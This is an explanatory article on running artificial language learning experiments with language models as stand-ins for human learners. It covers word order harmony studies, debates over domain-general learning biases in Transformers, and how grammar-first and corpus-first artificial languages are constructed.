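# Language models as substitute learners in artificial language learning experiments

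## What are artificial language learning experiments, and what can they not do with people?

In artificial language learning experiments, researchers in psychology and linguistics invent a small language, expose people to part of it, and test what they have learned. The main aim is to find out which grammatical patterns people learn easily. Watching children at home cannot answer this, because real languages differ in many ways at once and nobody has a full record of what any one child has heard, whereas with an invented language the experimenter chooses every phrase.

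In recent years researchers have run the same kind of experiment on language models, neural networks that learn to predict words in text. They have done so largely because of what the human experiments found and because a person can learn so little language in an hour.

### A study of noun phrases

Culbertson, Smolensky and Legendre (2012), in *Learning biases predict a word order universal*, studied where learners prefer to put a noun relative to its modifiers. English puts adjectives and numerals before the noun, and Thai puts both after it. Linguists call both orders harmonic because the head of the phrase, here the noun, comes consistently before or consistently after its dependents. Hebrew has a non-harmonic order, with adjectives after the noun and most numerals before it. The opposite mixture, "red birds" alongside "birds three", occurs in Sinhala and a few dozen other languages. The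 linguist Joseph Greenberg included its rarity as Universal 18 in his 1963 list of regularities across languages.

Culbertson (2015) reports in *Syntactic universals in the lab* that 65 English-speaking undergraduates each attended one 45-minute session. An on-screen alien named Glermi taught them ten made-up nouns for unfamiliar objects, along with five or six adjectives and as many numerals (published descriptions differ). They then heard 80 two-word phrases with pictures, each combining a noun with an adjective or a numeral, and matched phrases to pictures in 80 trials. Finally, they described 80 pictures in the new language. IGERT's *Evidence for knowledge of syntactic rules without linguistic experience*, a page from the graduate training programme behind the work, gives two sample phrases, "geej slergena" for a blue slergena and "slergena glawb" for three of them.

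Each of the four groups heard a different dominant order, which Glermi used in 70% of phrases. Glermi reversed it at random in the other 30%, so no word went reliably with either position. People often regularise this kind of variation, which means they produce the more common form even more often than they heard it. All four groups heard the same amount of variation, so if one group regularised more than another, the difference had to come from how learners responded to the pattern itself.

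The results matched how common each pattern is among the world's languages fairly closely. The table below compares the adults' behaviour with the counts for 851 languages from Culbertson and Newport (2015), *Harmonic biases in child learners*.

| Dominant order in training | In English words | Share of languages | What the adults did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both modifiers before the noun | red birds, three birds | 27% | Regularised strongly |
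| Both modifiers after the noun | birds red, birds three | 52% | Regularised strongly |
| Adjective after, numeral before | birds red, three birds | 17% | Regularised less |
| Adjective before, numeral after | red birds, birds three | 4% | Did not regularise; shifted towards a harmonic order |

English speakers regularised the noun-first language as readily as the one that resembled English, so they were not simply applying English word order to new words. Learners of the rarest pattern tended to keep its adjectives in place but put numerals before the noun more often than Glermi had. In the original experiment, participants earned points for matching the alien's next phrase, which rewards guessing the more common order. But a replication without that feedback produced the same result.

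The evidence for harmony is stronger than the evidence for a difference between the two mixed patterns. Goldberg (2013), in *Substantive learning bias or an effect of familiarity?*, pointed out that the overall difference between the two mixed groups was only marginally significant and came from the numerals. The groups barely differed in how readily they extended the order of adjectives.

### Where the method came from

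The earliest experiments used meaningless strings, and the older name "artificial grammar learning" belongs to that tradition. Culbertson and Schuler (2019), in *Artificial Language Learning in Children*, trace the tradition to two psychologists of the 1960s. In 1963, Martin Braine taught nonsense words to nine- and ten-year-olds. Unknown to the children, the words fell into two classes, and every phrase was a word from the first class followed by a word from the second. The children learned the rule and applied it to new combinations. In experiments published from 1967, Arthur Reber asked whether people could become sensitive to the structure of such material without being taught it or being aware of what they knew.

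In the 1990s Jenny Saffran and colleagues began using the method with infants. Their best-known experiments, from 1996, examined how infants find words in continuous speech, which has no reliable pauses between words. They explored whether infants do this by statistical learning, which means tracking which sounds tend to occur together and using that record to work out where words begin and end. Other laboratories then studied grammar. In 1999 Rebecca Gómez and LouAnn Gerken played one-year-olds a few minutes of nonsense strings that followed a small grammar. Afterwards the infants listened longer to new strings that fitted the grammar than to strings that broke it, even when the test used entirely different words. But infants limit how far they generalise. Gerken showed in 2006 that when every string of the form AAB ended in the syllable "di", infants learned that narrower pattern rather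 than AAB in general.

### Three ways to look for a preference

Many experiments measure ease of learning by giving different groups different languages and comparing their scores. Culbertson describes one by Morten Christiansen from 2000, in which 40 undergraduates retyped 30 strings of consonants and then judged new ones. Half the participants had a grammar with consistent head order and half had an inconsistent one. The consistent group was better at rejecting bad strings, but no better at accepting good ones. A later study by Harry Tily, Michael Frank and Florian Jaeger taught 285 online volunteers languages with each of the six possible orders of subject, verb and object. Subject-verb-object was the easiest to learn, followed by subject-object-verb, the most common order in the world. But subject-verb-object is also the order of English, so the ranking mixes any preference the learners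 had with what they already knew.

Regularisation studies, of which Glermi's language is an example, add random variation to a language and observe what learners do with it. Hudson Kam and Newport (2009), in *Getting it right by getting it wrong*, developed the approach with a larger language and longer training. Their 50 undergraduates learned 36 nouns and 12 verbs over eight half-hour sessions, followed by a test session. When a small grammatical word was sometimes present and sometimes absent, the adults reproduced roughly the proportions they had heard. When the researchers spread the inconsistency over more competing forms, the adults regularised instead. Children regularise more freely, and they also do it outside the laboratory. Austin, Schuler and colleagues (2022), in *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input*, note that deaf children who learn American Sign Language from parents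 who are not native signers make their parents' inconsistent usage regular.

This design is useful because it can detect slight preferences. A person can learn the vocabulary, hear both orders often enough to copy either, and still favor one. Even a slight preference may matter a good deal over time. Kenny Smith and Elizabeth Wonnacott trained people in chains, using each person's output to teach the next. The first learner in a chain more or less copied the variation, but over five learners it tended to disappear.

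In an extrapolation study, the training leaves out the crucial examples. Culbertson and David Adger taught English speakers phrases with a noun followed by one modifier, equivalent to "mugs green" and "mugs these". They then asked participants to choose an order for phrases with two modifiers, which the training had never included. A learner who kept the English order of modifiers would say "mugs these green". Participants preferred "mugs green these", which keeps the adjective next to the noun. That order reflects meaning, because "green" combines with "mugs" to describe a kind of object, and "these" then picks out particular examples of it. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) explains that researchers value this design because the training phrases fit either rule equally well, so the choice between them has to come from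 something the learner brings to the task. The learner may still have acquired it from an earlier language.

### What people cannot do in a laboratory

In the 2012 study, participants heard only about 160 phrases, or some 320 words, before the test, apart from the vocabulary drill. The language had no verbs or sentences. A preference that depends on how noun phrases are used in clauses, or that emerges only after long exposure, therefore could not have appeared.

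Younger learners need even smaller languages. When Culbertson and Newport repeated the experiment with 48 children aged six and seven, they cut the vocabulary to four nouns, three adjectives and three numerals. Earlier work suggested that children of this age would need three to five days to learn even that much, so the researchers made the modifiers resemble English words, such as "bluth" for blue and "threz" for three. The children could then manage in two sessions. They were split among four languages, so each language had only about a dozen learners, and the researchers had to exclude a further 12 children, some because they were fussy or did not finish. Infant studies also use small groups, and researchers infer learning from how long a baby listens to each kind of string.

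Adults are easier to test, but they already know a language. Goldberg argued that this alone might explain why the 2012 participants handled the Hebrew-like mixture better than its opposite. Some may have known Spanish or Hebrew. The original researchers sent out a questionnaire to check, but only 23 people, spread over four groups, answered. English could also be responsible, because its adjectives sometimes follow nouns and pronouns, as in "something blue" or "he hammered the metal flat". In a corpus of 450 million words, Goldberg found about 25,000 cases of "something" followed by an adjective, but only a couple of hundred in which a numeral followed the noun it counted. English speakers have therefore had far more practice with orders like "birds red" than with orders like "birds three".

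The clean experiment would be to raise children from birth on languages that differ in a single rule, but this would be unethical. Researchers can't always rely on observing natural language learning instead because, as Culbertson and Schuler point out, if no community speaks a language with a given pattern, there are no children to observe learning it.

### Partial remedies

Researchers can address the problem of prior language by choosing learners whose first language would bias them against the predicted result. English is harmonic in its noun phrase, so English speakers might have learned to expect adjectives and numerals on the same side of the noun. That would favour both harmonic orders, including the one English lacks. In *A learning bias for word order harmony*, Culbertson, Franck and colleagues (2020) therefore tested 90 children whose first language was French or Hebrew, both of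 which put most adjectives after the noun and numerals before it. If the children were transferring a general pattern from their first language, they should have favoured the non-harmonic orders.

Of the 90 children, 71 mostly produced a harmonic order, whatever they had heard in training. Only 16 settled on a non-harmonic order, and 15 of those used the order of their own language. This is good evidence that native-language transfer does not account for the preference in children. However, the result is based on which pattern the children drifted towards. Regularisation is usually measured by whether learners use the dominant order more often than they heard it in training, which here was in 75% of phrases. Only one of the eight groups, French speakers who had heard the noun first, clearly did so.

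The adults' results were harder to interpret because nearly all the French- and Hebrew-speaking students in the same project also knew English. Of the 159 students whom the researchers could analyse, 120 favoured a harmonic order, but 82 of those chose the English one. Students with better English were no more likely to choose the English order, but any substantial experience of English might have been enough to influence them. University students who know no English are difficult to find.

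Other researchers avoid speech. Holtz, Culbertson and Kirby (2026), in *Category-specific and system-wide preferences in competition*, used videos of silent gestures to reduce the influence of participants' native language. Their participants again favoured consistent orders. Harmony did not reliably appear in earlier studies where people improvised gestures without learning a system, so the preference may depend on having a system to generalise from. The gesture language was also limited, with each participant learning four meanings from 32 training videos.

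None of these remedies identifies the source of the preference. It could come from a domain-general tendency to favor simplicity across many kinds of pattern, since one rule for the position of the noun is simpler than two, or it could be specific to language. Linguists have debated this for decades, and both accounts predict that people will learn harmonic languages well.

### Implausible and impossible languages

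Harmony is a tendency with exceptions, and it is much stronger between some phrases than others. Most languages put verbs and adpositions (prepositions such as "in", which come before the noun, and postpositions, which follow it) on the same side of their objects. Among 981 languages that Culbertson and colleagues tabulated in 2020, 454 put the verb before its object and use prepositions, 472 put the verb after its object and use postpositions, and only 55 mix the two patterns. By contrast, the order of verb and object does little to predict the order of noun and adjective.

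*Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (Xu, Kuribayashi et al., 2025) calls a language implausible if it violates a correlation of this kind. English with postpositions ("she read the book the garden in") would qualify, though people could presumably learn it, as speakers of comparable languages do. An impossible language is one that linguists consider beyond human capacity. The paper gives the example of a rule that requires a speaker to count beyond two positions in a sentence, which no known language has. A language that marked negation by inserting a word after the fourth word, whatever that word was, would have such a rule.

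A pattern may be missing from the world's languages because nobody can learn it or because the right historical accidents never occurred, and deciding between these explanations is partly a matter of theory. Languages also can't simply be counted as independent cases, since related languages inherit features and neighbours borrow them. According to the Max Planck Society's *Enduring patterns in the world's languages* (2025), an analysis that allowed for both effects across more than 1,700 languages found statistical support for about a third of 191 proposed universals, with word order among the best supported. In *Cognitive Biases, Linguistic Universals, and Constraint-Based Grammar Learning*, Culbertson, Smolensky and Wilson (2013) note that a theory made only of absolute bans must either forbid the rare order that puts adjectives before nouns but numerals after them ("red birds", "birds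 three") or treat it as no worse than the alternatives. They propose instead that learners start with different prior probabilities for different patterns, which enough evidence can override.

### How a language model learns

A language model has weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, which together turn a stretch of text into a probability for every word that might come next. Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training the network receives some text and assigns probabilities to the next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. Over a text of *N* tokens, training aims to make this quantity small:

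L = −(1/*N*) Σ log P(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

The negative of each term in the sum is the surprisal of one token, which is higher the less probable the token was under the model. Perplexity and several other measures of learning are based on the same probabilities. Other models, called masked models, learn to fill in hidden words using the context on both sides. Xu and colleagues trained both kinds.

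Experiments on invented languages usually train a model from scratch, with weights that begin as random numbers, so the model has no English, French or Hebrew to transfer. A commercial chatbot would be a poor substitute because it has already been trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text and, like Goldberg's undergraduates, could transfer patterns from a language it had already learned. A model trained from scratch still has inductive biases, because the design of the network and the training procedure favour some generalisations over others.

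During training, researchers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. They can test a checkpoint on thousands of sentences without teaching it anything, whereas a person may learn from the test. Comparing checkpoints shows whether a model learned one language more slowly than another, even if it eventually did equally well on both.

Two models trained on the same corpus can also behave differently because of their random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's starting weights and, usually, the order of its training text. Careful experimenters therefore repeat each run with different seeds. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld trained networks of three sizes with five seeds each. They trained every network for 40 passes through a corpus of 100 million tokens and kept the checkpoint that best predicted text held back from training. Their five seeds resemble five participants only loosely,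 because the models start from different points but are all trained on the same text, while no two people have heard the same language.

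## Why might a language model stand in for a human learner?

Researchers run artificial language learning experiments on language models for several reasons, and each requires something different of the model. For some purposes, the experimenter only needs to control everything the model is exposed to. For others, the model must have no language-specific biases, or its biases must resemble those of people.

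### Control and scale

Warstadt (2022), in *What Neural Networks Can Teach Us About Language Acquisition*, describes the general problem as finding out how changing a learner's input affects what they learn. According to old stories, the pharaoh Psamtik and the emperor Frederick II investigated this by raising children without language. Warstadt gives three reasons to study neural networks instead: ethics, expense and the range of experiments they allow.

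The participants in the noun-phrase study heard about 320 words. Xu and colleagues trained each of their models on 12 passes through 100 million words of Wikipedia text. In each model's text, they reversed one kind of word order, such as the order of verb and object, but kept the subordinate clauses, rare words and irregularities of ordinary prose. The models could therefore show preferences that would not appear in an experiment as short as the noun-phrase study. An experimenter can also train a network on English, then start again from the same random weights and train it on English with postpositions.

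Such control is useful only if the results bear on people. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, argue that researchers should therefore train models that have no significant advantages over humans. If a model learns a rule from less evidence than a child has, the child's evidence is probably sufficient too. If a model fails despite having far more evidence than a child, people would probably also fail in the same circumstances. Results are harder to interpret when a model with a large advantage succeeds or a model with a handicap fails, because a child might have done the opposite. They conclude that the best model learner would have surroundings and innate abilities as rich as possible, but no richer than a human's.

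Warstadt and Bowman also argue that a model's successes are more informative than its failures. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) disputes this, because a model may pass a test in a way people would not, or the test may not measure the grammatical property. Comparing two languages on equivalent tests partly addresses this concern, unless a shortcut works in one language but not the other.

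### Why the models are small

The strongest language models can already use many languages, and they are trained on far more text than any person reads. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025) converts training text into years of experience by assuming that a child hears about 30,000 words a day. At that rate, a corpus of 100 million words corresponds to about nine years. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was trained on the equivalent of 730 years, and a small version of Meta's LLaMA from 2024 was trained on more than 820,000.

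Commercial systems also have undisclosed training histories. English speakers accept "Who did you say loves Sue?" but reject "Who did you say that loves Sue?", and recent versions of ChatGPT appear to handle this contrast. Ziv and colleagues explain that nobody can draw a conclusion from this because OpenAI has not described the training in enough detail, the training text may include linguistics papers about this rule, and later training guided by people may also have contributed.

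These experiments also require models that a university laboratory can train many times. Xu and colleagues made five altered versions each of English and Japanese and trained two kinds of model on every version with three random seeds, for a total of 60 training runs, not counting those on the unaltered languages. A university laboratory could not train a frontier system 60 times.

Small models still differ from children in important ways. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) discusses the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on no more than 100 million words. Many of the best entries were trained on the same text hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The models in these experiments also learn from tidy written text, without seeing what it describes or talking to anyone about it. When a model fails,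 the cause may be its size or its lack of such experience.

### The existence proof

The most disputed argument concerns where human preferences come from. People seem to find harmonic languages easier than non-harmonic ones. If a learner without any language-specific bias does too, then such a bias is not necessary for that preference.

This reasoning predates today's models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) traces a version of it to Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais, who in 1997 applied it to latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that learns relations between words from the documents in which they occur. They presented the method as an existence proof that a general mechanism could acquire word knowledge on the scale of a child's growing vocabulary. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) argued for testing proposed innate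 constraints on grammar the same way, because people's intuitions about what can be learned may be unreliable.

Researchers can use a model to refute a claim that something is necessary, even if the model does not resemble a person at all. Suzuki and Sugawara compare language models with the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of token on a grid and moved any token when fewer than, for example, a third of its neighbours were of its own kind. The grid became segregated even though tokens could stay in place without a majority of similar neighbours. This weakened the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, though it did not show how any real city became segregated. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. Suzuki and Sugawara argue that current language models do not provide a how-actually explanation of human language, which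 would identify the mechanism that really operates.

For word order harmony, the full argument runs as follows:

1. The model has no bias that exists only for language.
2. The model learns harmonic languages more easily than otherwise similar non-harmonic ones.
3. A learner can therefore prefer harmony without a language-specific bias.
4. If people have the same general biases and learn under comparable conditions, their preference may have the same source.

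For the comparison to be valid, differences in learning must come from the grammar rather than from how researchers made the corpus. Xu and colleagues used software to parse and reorder real sentences, and its mistakes made the altered corpora noisier than the originals. They accept that this noise might explain some or all of the disadvantage they found for the altered languages. But most of those languages were about as predictable as the real ones, which would be surprising if the errors had badly damaged the text.

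The last step of the argument is the weakest, because even if the rest is sound, it shows only that general biases could produce the preference. People might have both general biases and a language-specific one, or only a language-specific one. Xu and colleagues therefore claim only that their result should raise our confidence in a domain-general explanation.

### Is a Transformer a general learner?

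Nearly all modern language models use a network design called the Transformer. Xu and colleagues argue that its learning biases must be domain-general, because it also works well on images and protein sequences. Chemla and Nefdt (2024) reject the description "domain-general" in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* and distinguish several things it might mean.

A learner that goes beyond its examples needs biases, because a finite set of sentences always fits many grammars and the learner must favour some of them. Hardly anyone in the debate disputes this. The existence proof requires only that none of a general learner's biases be specific to language.

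A general learner might instead be an ordinary one, chosen without regard to the task. Chemla and Nefdt argue that Transformers do not qualify because developers have tested enormous numbers of networks and kept those that did best on benchmarks, many of which test language. A modern model has therefore been optimised twice, first when its design was selected and again when it was trained. A design selected for learning human languages will, unsurprisingly, learn them well. A fair test would pick learners at random from those without language-specific biases and check whether they learn as people do from the same input. Chemla and Nefdt know of no attempt to do this.

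The term can also mean that a learner treats every domain alike. Chemla and Nefdt reply that a large network could contain separate parts for separate tasks and a mechanism that sends each input to the right one. This is a reasonable objection to citing a large model's many abilities as evidence. It applies less to a small network that starts from random weights and trains only on text, where the question is what the network's design favours.

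Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, defend the usual description of Transformers as domain-general learners. In cognitive science, they say, a learner is domain-general if its biases do not restrict it to language, and Transformers meet that standard. The linguists Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz had pointed out that a network's biases depend on its architecture. Futrell and Mahowald reply that if this made a bias domain-specific, every learner would be domain-specific. Their example is information locality, a tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. A bias towards such patterns suits language but may also be useful elsewhere.

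A learner that can learn other things may still be best suited to language. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) found that standard Transformers are better suited to natural language than to computer code, and poorly suited to algorithmic tasks. Small design changes, such as using a different mathematical function inside the network's units, produced much better results on particular tasks. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) found that specialised designs often carried over well between related datasets, but weakly or not at all between natural language and mathematics. Both results concern how well a design fits a task, not what a large enough model can eventually learn.

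The premise should therefore be only that nobody wrote a rule about heads and dependents into the Transformer's design. Transformers are not neutral between language and everything else, and selection may have made them better suited to the languages that developers care about, most of which are harmonic. If a Transformer prefers harmony, that still shows that a learner can have this preference without a built-in rule. To show that the preference has nothing to do with language, researchers would also need to find it in networks that nobody had selected for their performance on language.

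### A stand-in for which theory?

Ziv and colleagues object that the existence proof is incomplete even if its premises hold. They distinguish three kinds of theory of human language. Generative theories, in the tradition of Noam Chomsky, give the learner strong linguistic biases. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi has proposed a second kind, in which language models are themselves the theories. Ziv and colleagues reject this, partly because a model assigns probabilities but does not separate what is incorrect from what is merely unlikely. That leaves a third kind, which is less biased towards language than generative theories and for which a language model is only a proxy. Ziv and colleagues complain that researchers who reason this way rarely describe the theory, so nobody can tell whether the model is a good proxy for it.

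They tested the idea on eight models, including several trained on a child-sized amount of text. One test used questions such as "Which boy did you say that Kim hated and that Mary loved yesterday?" English speakers reject the version that ends "loved Ann yesterday", because a question of this type must leave a gap in both clauses. A model passed if it gave the correct continuation even a slightly higher probability than the incorrect one. Every model failed in the vast majority of cases except LLaMA, which was trained on the equivalent of 820,000 years of reading.

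These failures count against the claim that ordinary text is enough for a learner without linguistic biases. But the vagueness of the proxy argument weakens this conclusion too, because supporters of an unspecified theory can always reply that the models were poor proxies for it.

Ziv and colleagues acknowledge further gaps in the inference from what is easy to learn to what is common in the world's languages. A small difference in learnability might not explain a strong pattern across languages, and a pattern might have another cause, such as the needs of communication. They suggest placing the learner inside a simulation of cultural evolution, where small differences can grow over generations.

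Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, describe a simulation of this kind that they published with Fausto Carcassi in 2021. Each of its 300 generations had ten small neural networks, which learned the meaning of a quantifier (a word such as "some" or "most") from the judgements of the previous generation. The first generation had random meanings. Under many settings, the meanings came to share a property called monotonicity, which simple quantifiers in human languages generally have. The result shows how a learning bias could shape a language, though only for networks that learned one word and never used it to communicate.

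### How much can either result tell us?

Xu and colleagues argue that either result of their experiment would have been informative. If Transformers favor harmony, a domain-general explanation becomes more credible. If they learn harmonic and non-harmonic languages equally easily, then biases sufficient for learning a language do not automatically produce harmony, and people may have some special mechanism that does.

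Invented numbers show how far this goes. Let *G* be the hypothesis that people's preference comes from domain-general biases, and give it a prior probability of 0.5. Suppose that a model would show the preference with probability 0.8 if *G* is true, since it would probably share the relevant biases, and with probability 0.5 if *G* is false. By Bayes' rule:

P(*G* | preference found) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.62

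P(*G* | preference not found) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29

Both results change the probability, so Xu and colleagues are right in this case. With these numbers, the negative result would change it more. But this depends on how likely the network would be to prefer harmony if *G* were false, and Chemla and Nefdt's argument suggests that this probability could be higher. If developers have selected networks that suit human languages, a network may prefer harmony whatever the source of the human preference. In the table, this probability increases while the other numbers stay fixed.

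| Chance that the model shows the preference if *G* is false | Probability of *G* if the preference appears | Probability of *G* if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row the likelihoods are equal, so we learn nothing about *G* from the experiment. Repeating an experiment helps only if the repetitions are independent. Starting from the first row, two independent positive results would raise the probability to about 0.72, but results from two Transformers with different random seeds are far from independent because the networks share a design. Evidence from a different kind of network would be more valuable than evidence from a second Transformer.

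Xu and colleagues also use their result to support the human experiments. They argue that because those experiments used tiny languages, finding the same preference in models trained on realistic text is a reason to believe that people really have it. The argument depends on models and people tending to have the same biases.

### Networks as thermometers

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik use networks more modestly, to measure how easy something is to learn. They hypothesize that languages tend to have words for the meanings that are easier to learn. They imagine all the possible meanings of a word laid out on a map, with easily learned meanings in warm regions and difficult ones in cold regions. They compare a network trained from scratch to a thermometer, because it can take finer readings of this map than a human experiment can.

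One of their experiments, published in 2019, tested monotonicity. "Many" is monotone because making the description more general cannot turn a true sentence false. If many people ride a heavy bike to work, then many people ride a bike to work. The phrase "at least 6 or at most 2" is not monotone, since adding a third bike rider to a group of two makes the sentence false and adding three more makes it true again. The researchers trained recurrent networks, an older design than the Transformer, to decide whether sentences containing new words with these kinds of meanings were true of a given scene. Over 30 runs, the networks usually reached a stable 95% accuracy sooner on "at least 4" than on "at least 6 or at most 2". The networks learned from feedback on each answer instead of by predicting text, so they were not language models, but the same reasoning applies to language models.

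The thermometer analogy is imperfect because thermometers all measure the same quantity, while ease of learning depends on the learner. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik accept that different learning mechanisms could favour different meanings, so they look for results that recur across network designs and regard human experiments as essential for checking whether a difference found in networks exists in people. Networks and people differed, for example, on conservativity, another property of simple quantifiers, which means that to judge "every dog barks" one needs to consider only dogs. Networks learned conservative meanings no more easily than others, but people found them easier when the sentence made clear that the new word was a quantifier.

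### Revising the models

In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose a research programme to make models more similar to people over time, without assuming that today's models learn as people do. Researchers would first collect pairs of possible and impossible languages with minimal differences between them. They would train models on each pair, work out which biases explain the differences in learning, and propose hypotheses linking these to biases in people. They would then change the models' design, training text or training objective so that the models separated the two kinds of language more clearly, and repeat the tests.

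Memory is their main example. Unlike people, many current models have in effect perfect memory for long sequences of words. Reducing this capacity might make a model rely more on nearby words, as human languages seem to do. The linking hypothesis would be that the model's memory corresponds to human memory. If the revised model separated possible from impossible languages better than the original, limited memory would become a more plausible explanation for the form of human languages. Once researchers trusted the models enough, they could also use them as evidence about languages that may or may not be possible.

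Under this programme, a model that easily learns an impossible language is as useful as one that struggles, because either result can guide the next revision. Futrell and Mahowald, who worked with Kallini and Potts on an earlier study of impossible languages, welcome the change from a pass-or-fail test to a search for biases. But the programme depends on knowing which languages are impossible. Futrell and Mahowald point out that volunteers in a 2003 experiment learned an "impossible" variant of Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian.

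The programme also conflicts with the existence proof. Chemla and Nefdt warn that if researchers optimise a model to develop as children do, they can no longer argue that this course of development arises naturally. The same applies to a model revised until it rejects impossible languages, since its success would partly reflect the revisions. Researchers could reduce the problem by testing the finished model on pairs of languages they had set aside. They could also learn from which revisions were needed. If limiting memory were enough to make the model separate possible from impossible languages, that would favour a domain-general explanation, whereas a need for built-in grammatical categories would favour a language-specific one.

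## How is an artificial language for a model made?

Researchers make languages for models in two ways. In bottom-up construction, they write a grammar and a word list, and a program generates sentences from them. In top-down construction, they take a corpus of real text and edit every sentence by rule. Xu and colleagues used these names in the first version of their paper but changed them to "grammar-first" and "corpus-first" in the published version.

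### A grammar with switches

In *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, White and Cotterell (2021) built 64 languages from one probabilistic context-free grammar. This kind of grammar is a list of rewriting rules, each with a probability. One rule turns a sentence into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and others expand those phrases until only words remain. When several rules could apply, a program picks one at random according to their probabilities, which White and Cotterell set by hand. Most of the words are invented but look like possible English words, with English plural and past-tense endings. Verbs agree with their subjects in number, and short particles mark subjects and objects.

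Six switches control the order of phrases. The head comes last when a switch is set to 0 and first when it is set to 1. A complementiser is a word like "that" in "I think that she left".

| Switch | Setting 0 | Setting 1 | Closest to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb phrase | Subject first | Verb phrase first | 0 |
| Object and verb | Object first | Verb first | 1 |
| Complementiser and its clause | Clause first | Complementiser first | 1 |
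| Adpositional phrases | Postpositions; phrase before the noun | Prepositions; phrase after the noun | 1 |
| Adjective and noun | Adjective first | Noun first | 0 |
| Relative clause and noun | Clause first | Noun first | 1 |

English is therefore roughly language 011101, Japanese is 000000 and Spanish is 011111. White and Cotterell generated their sentences only once, with every switch at 0, and recorded which switch governed each step. For each of the 2⁶ = 64 combinations, a program then went back through the same sentences and reversed the steps whose switches were at 1. This is one of their sentences in two of the languages, with English stand-ins for the invented words:

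| Language | Sentence | With English words, leaving out the particles |
|---|---|---|
| 000000 | me ob povify rel fusbenders sub serds sub povicateda sa strovokicizeda | me know who doctors guests arrived that said |
| 011101 | fusbenders rel povify me ob sub strovokicizeda sa serds sub povicateda | doctors who know me said that guests arrived |

The two languages differ in four switches, but only three affect this sentence because it has no adpositional phrase. The object switch moves "me" after "know" and the reported clause after "said". The complementiser switch puts "that" at the front of its clause, and the relative-clause switch puts "doctors" before the words that describe them.

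Each language has 100,000 sentences, which White and Cotterell divided into ten sets of 10,000. They trained a separate model on 8,000 sentences from each set and kept the rest for tuning and testing. This is a tiny training set for a language model, but the vocabulary is small and the grammar is simple.

### Why the reordering matters

Real languages may differ in how predictable they are, for reasons unrelated to word order. Reordering a single set of sentences removes this problem. The probability of a sentence's structure is the product of the probabilities of the *n* rules that generated it:

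P(structure) = P(*r*₁) × P(*r*₂) × … × P(*r*ₙ)

Reversing the two halves of a rule does not change its probability, so the product of the rule probabilities is the same in all 64 languages. Kuribayashi, Ueda and colleagues reused the languages for this reason in *Emergent Word Order Universals from Cognitively-Motivated Language Models* (2024). They argue that if one language is harder for a model than another, the difference can only come from the model's own biases.

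The equality in predictability applies to sentences together with their structures, but a model receives only the words. Two structures sometimes produce the same string of words, as in "old men and women", where the women may or may not be old. If this happens more often in one word order than in another, the strings in the two orders are not quite equally predictable.

### More orders and more constructions

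White and Cotterell's grammar cannot produce verb-subject-object order, which is found in languages such as Irish. Its rules always keep the verb and object together in one phrase, so the subject cannot come between them. Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026), in *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, rearranged the parts of each main clause after generating it, so their languages cover all six orders of subject, verb and object.

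Arzt and colleagues also separated two choices that the original grammar controlled with a single object switch. In that grammar, a language that puts "the book" before "read" must also put "that guests arrived" before "said". Real languages usually follow this pattern, but some, such as Agob-Ende-Kawam, put noun objects before the verb and clauses after it. With a separate switch for clauses, the new grammar has five switches in addition to the six basic orders, which gives 6 × 2⁵ = 192 languages.

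The vocabulary grew from about 1,400 invented words to 50,000. Within each word class (noun, verb or adjective), a few words are very common and most are rare, as in real text. Training a model took about two and a half minutes on the smaller corpus and five on the larger, so Arzt and colleagues could train ten models per language, 1,920 in total.

El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025), in *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, used a different formalism called categorial grammar. It has only a few general rules, and most of the information about word order is in the entries for individual words. The entry for the English verb "chased" is `(S\NP)/NP`. A forward slash means that the word combines with something to its right, and a backslash means that it combines with something to its left. "Chased" therefore combines first with a noun phrase on its right:

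chased + Jerry ⇒ `S\NP`

The result still needs a noun phrase on its left to become a sentence, S:

Tom + chased Jerry ⇒ S

Changing the verb's entry to `(S\NP)\NP` gives "Tom Jerry chased", the Japanese order. Adding a permutation rule lets a verb combine with its subject and object in either order, which makes verb-subject-object order possible. Combining the six orders of subject, verb and object with four two-way choices, for complementisers, adpositions, adjectives and relative clauses, gives 6 × 2⁴ = 96 languages.

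To generate a corpus, El-Naggar and colleagues:

1. choose the settings, which fix the direction of the slashes;
2. list every possible sequence of word categories up to ten words long;
3. run each sequence through a parser and keep those that form a sentence;
4. fill the surviving templates with random words.

They trained models on sentences of three to eight words, then tested them on longer ones, made partly by joining short templates. This balances the languages by sentence length but does not by itself guarantee that they are equally predictable. White and Cotterell's method very nearly guarantees this, because it starts from one set of sentences and reorders them.

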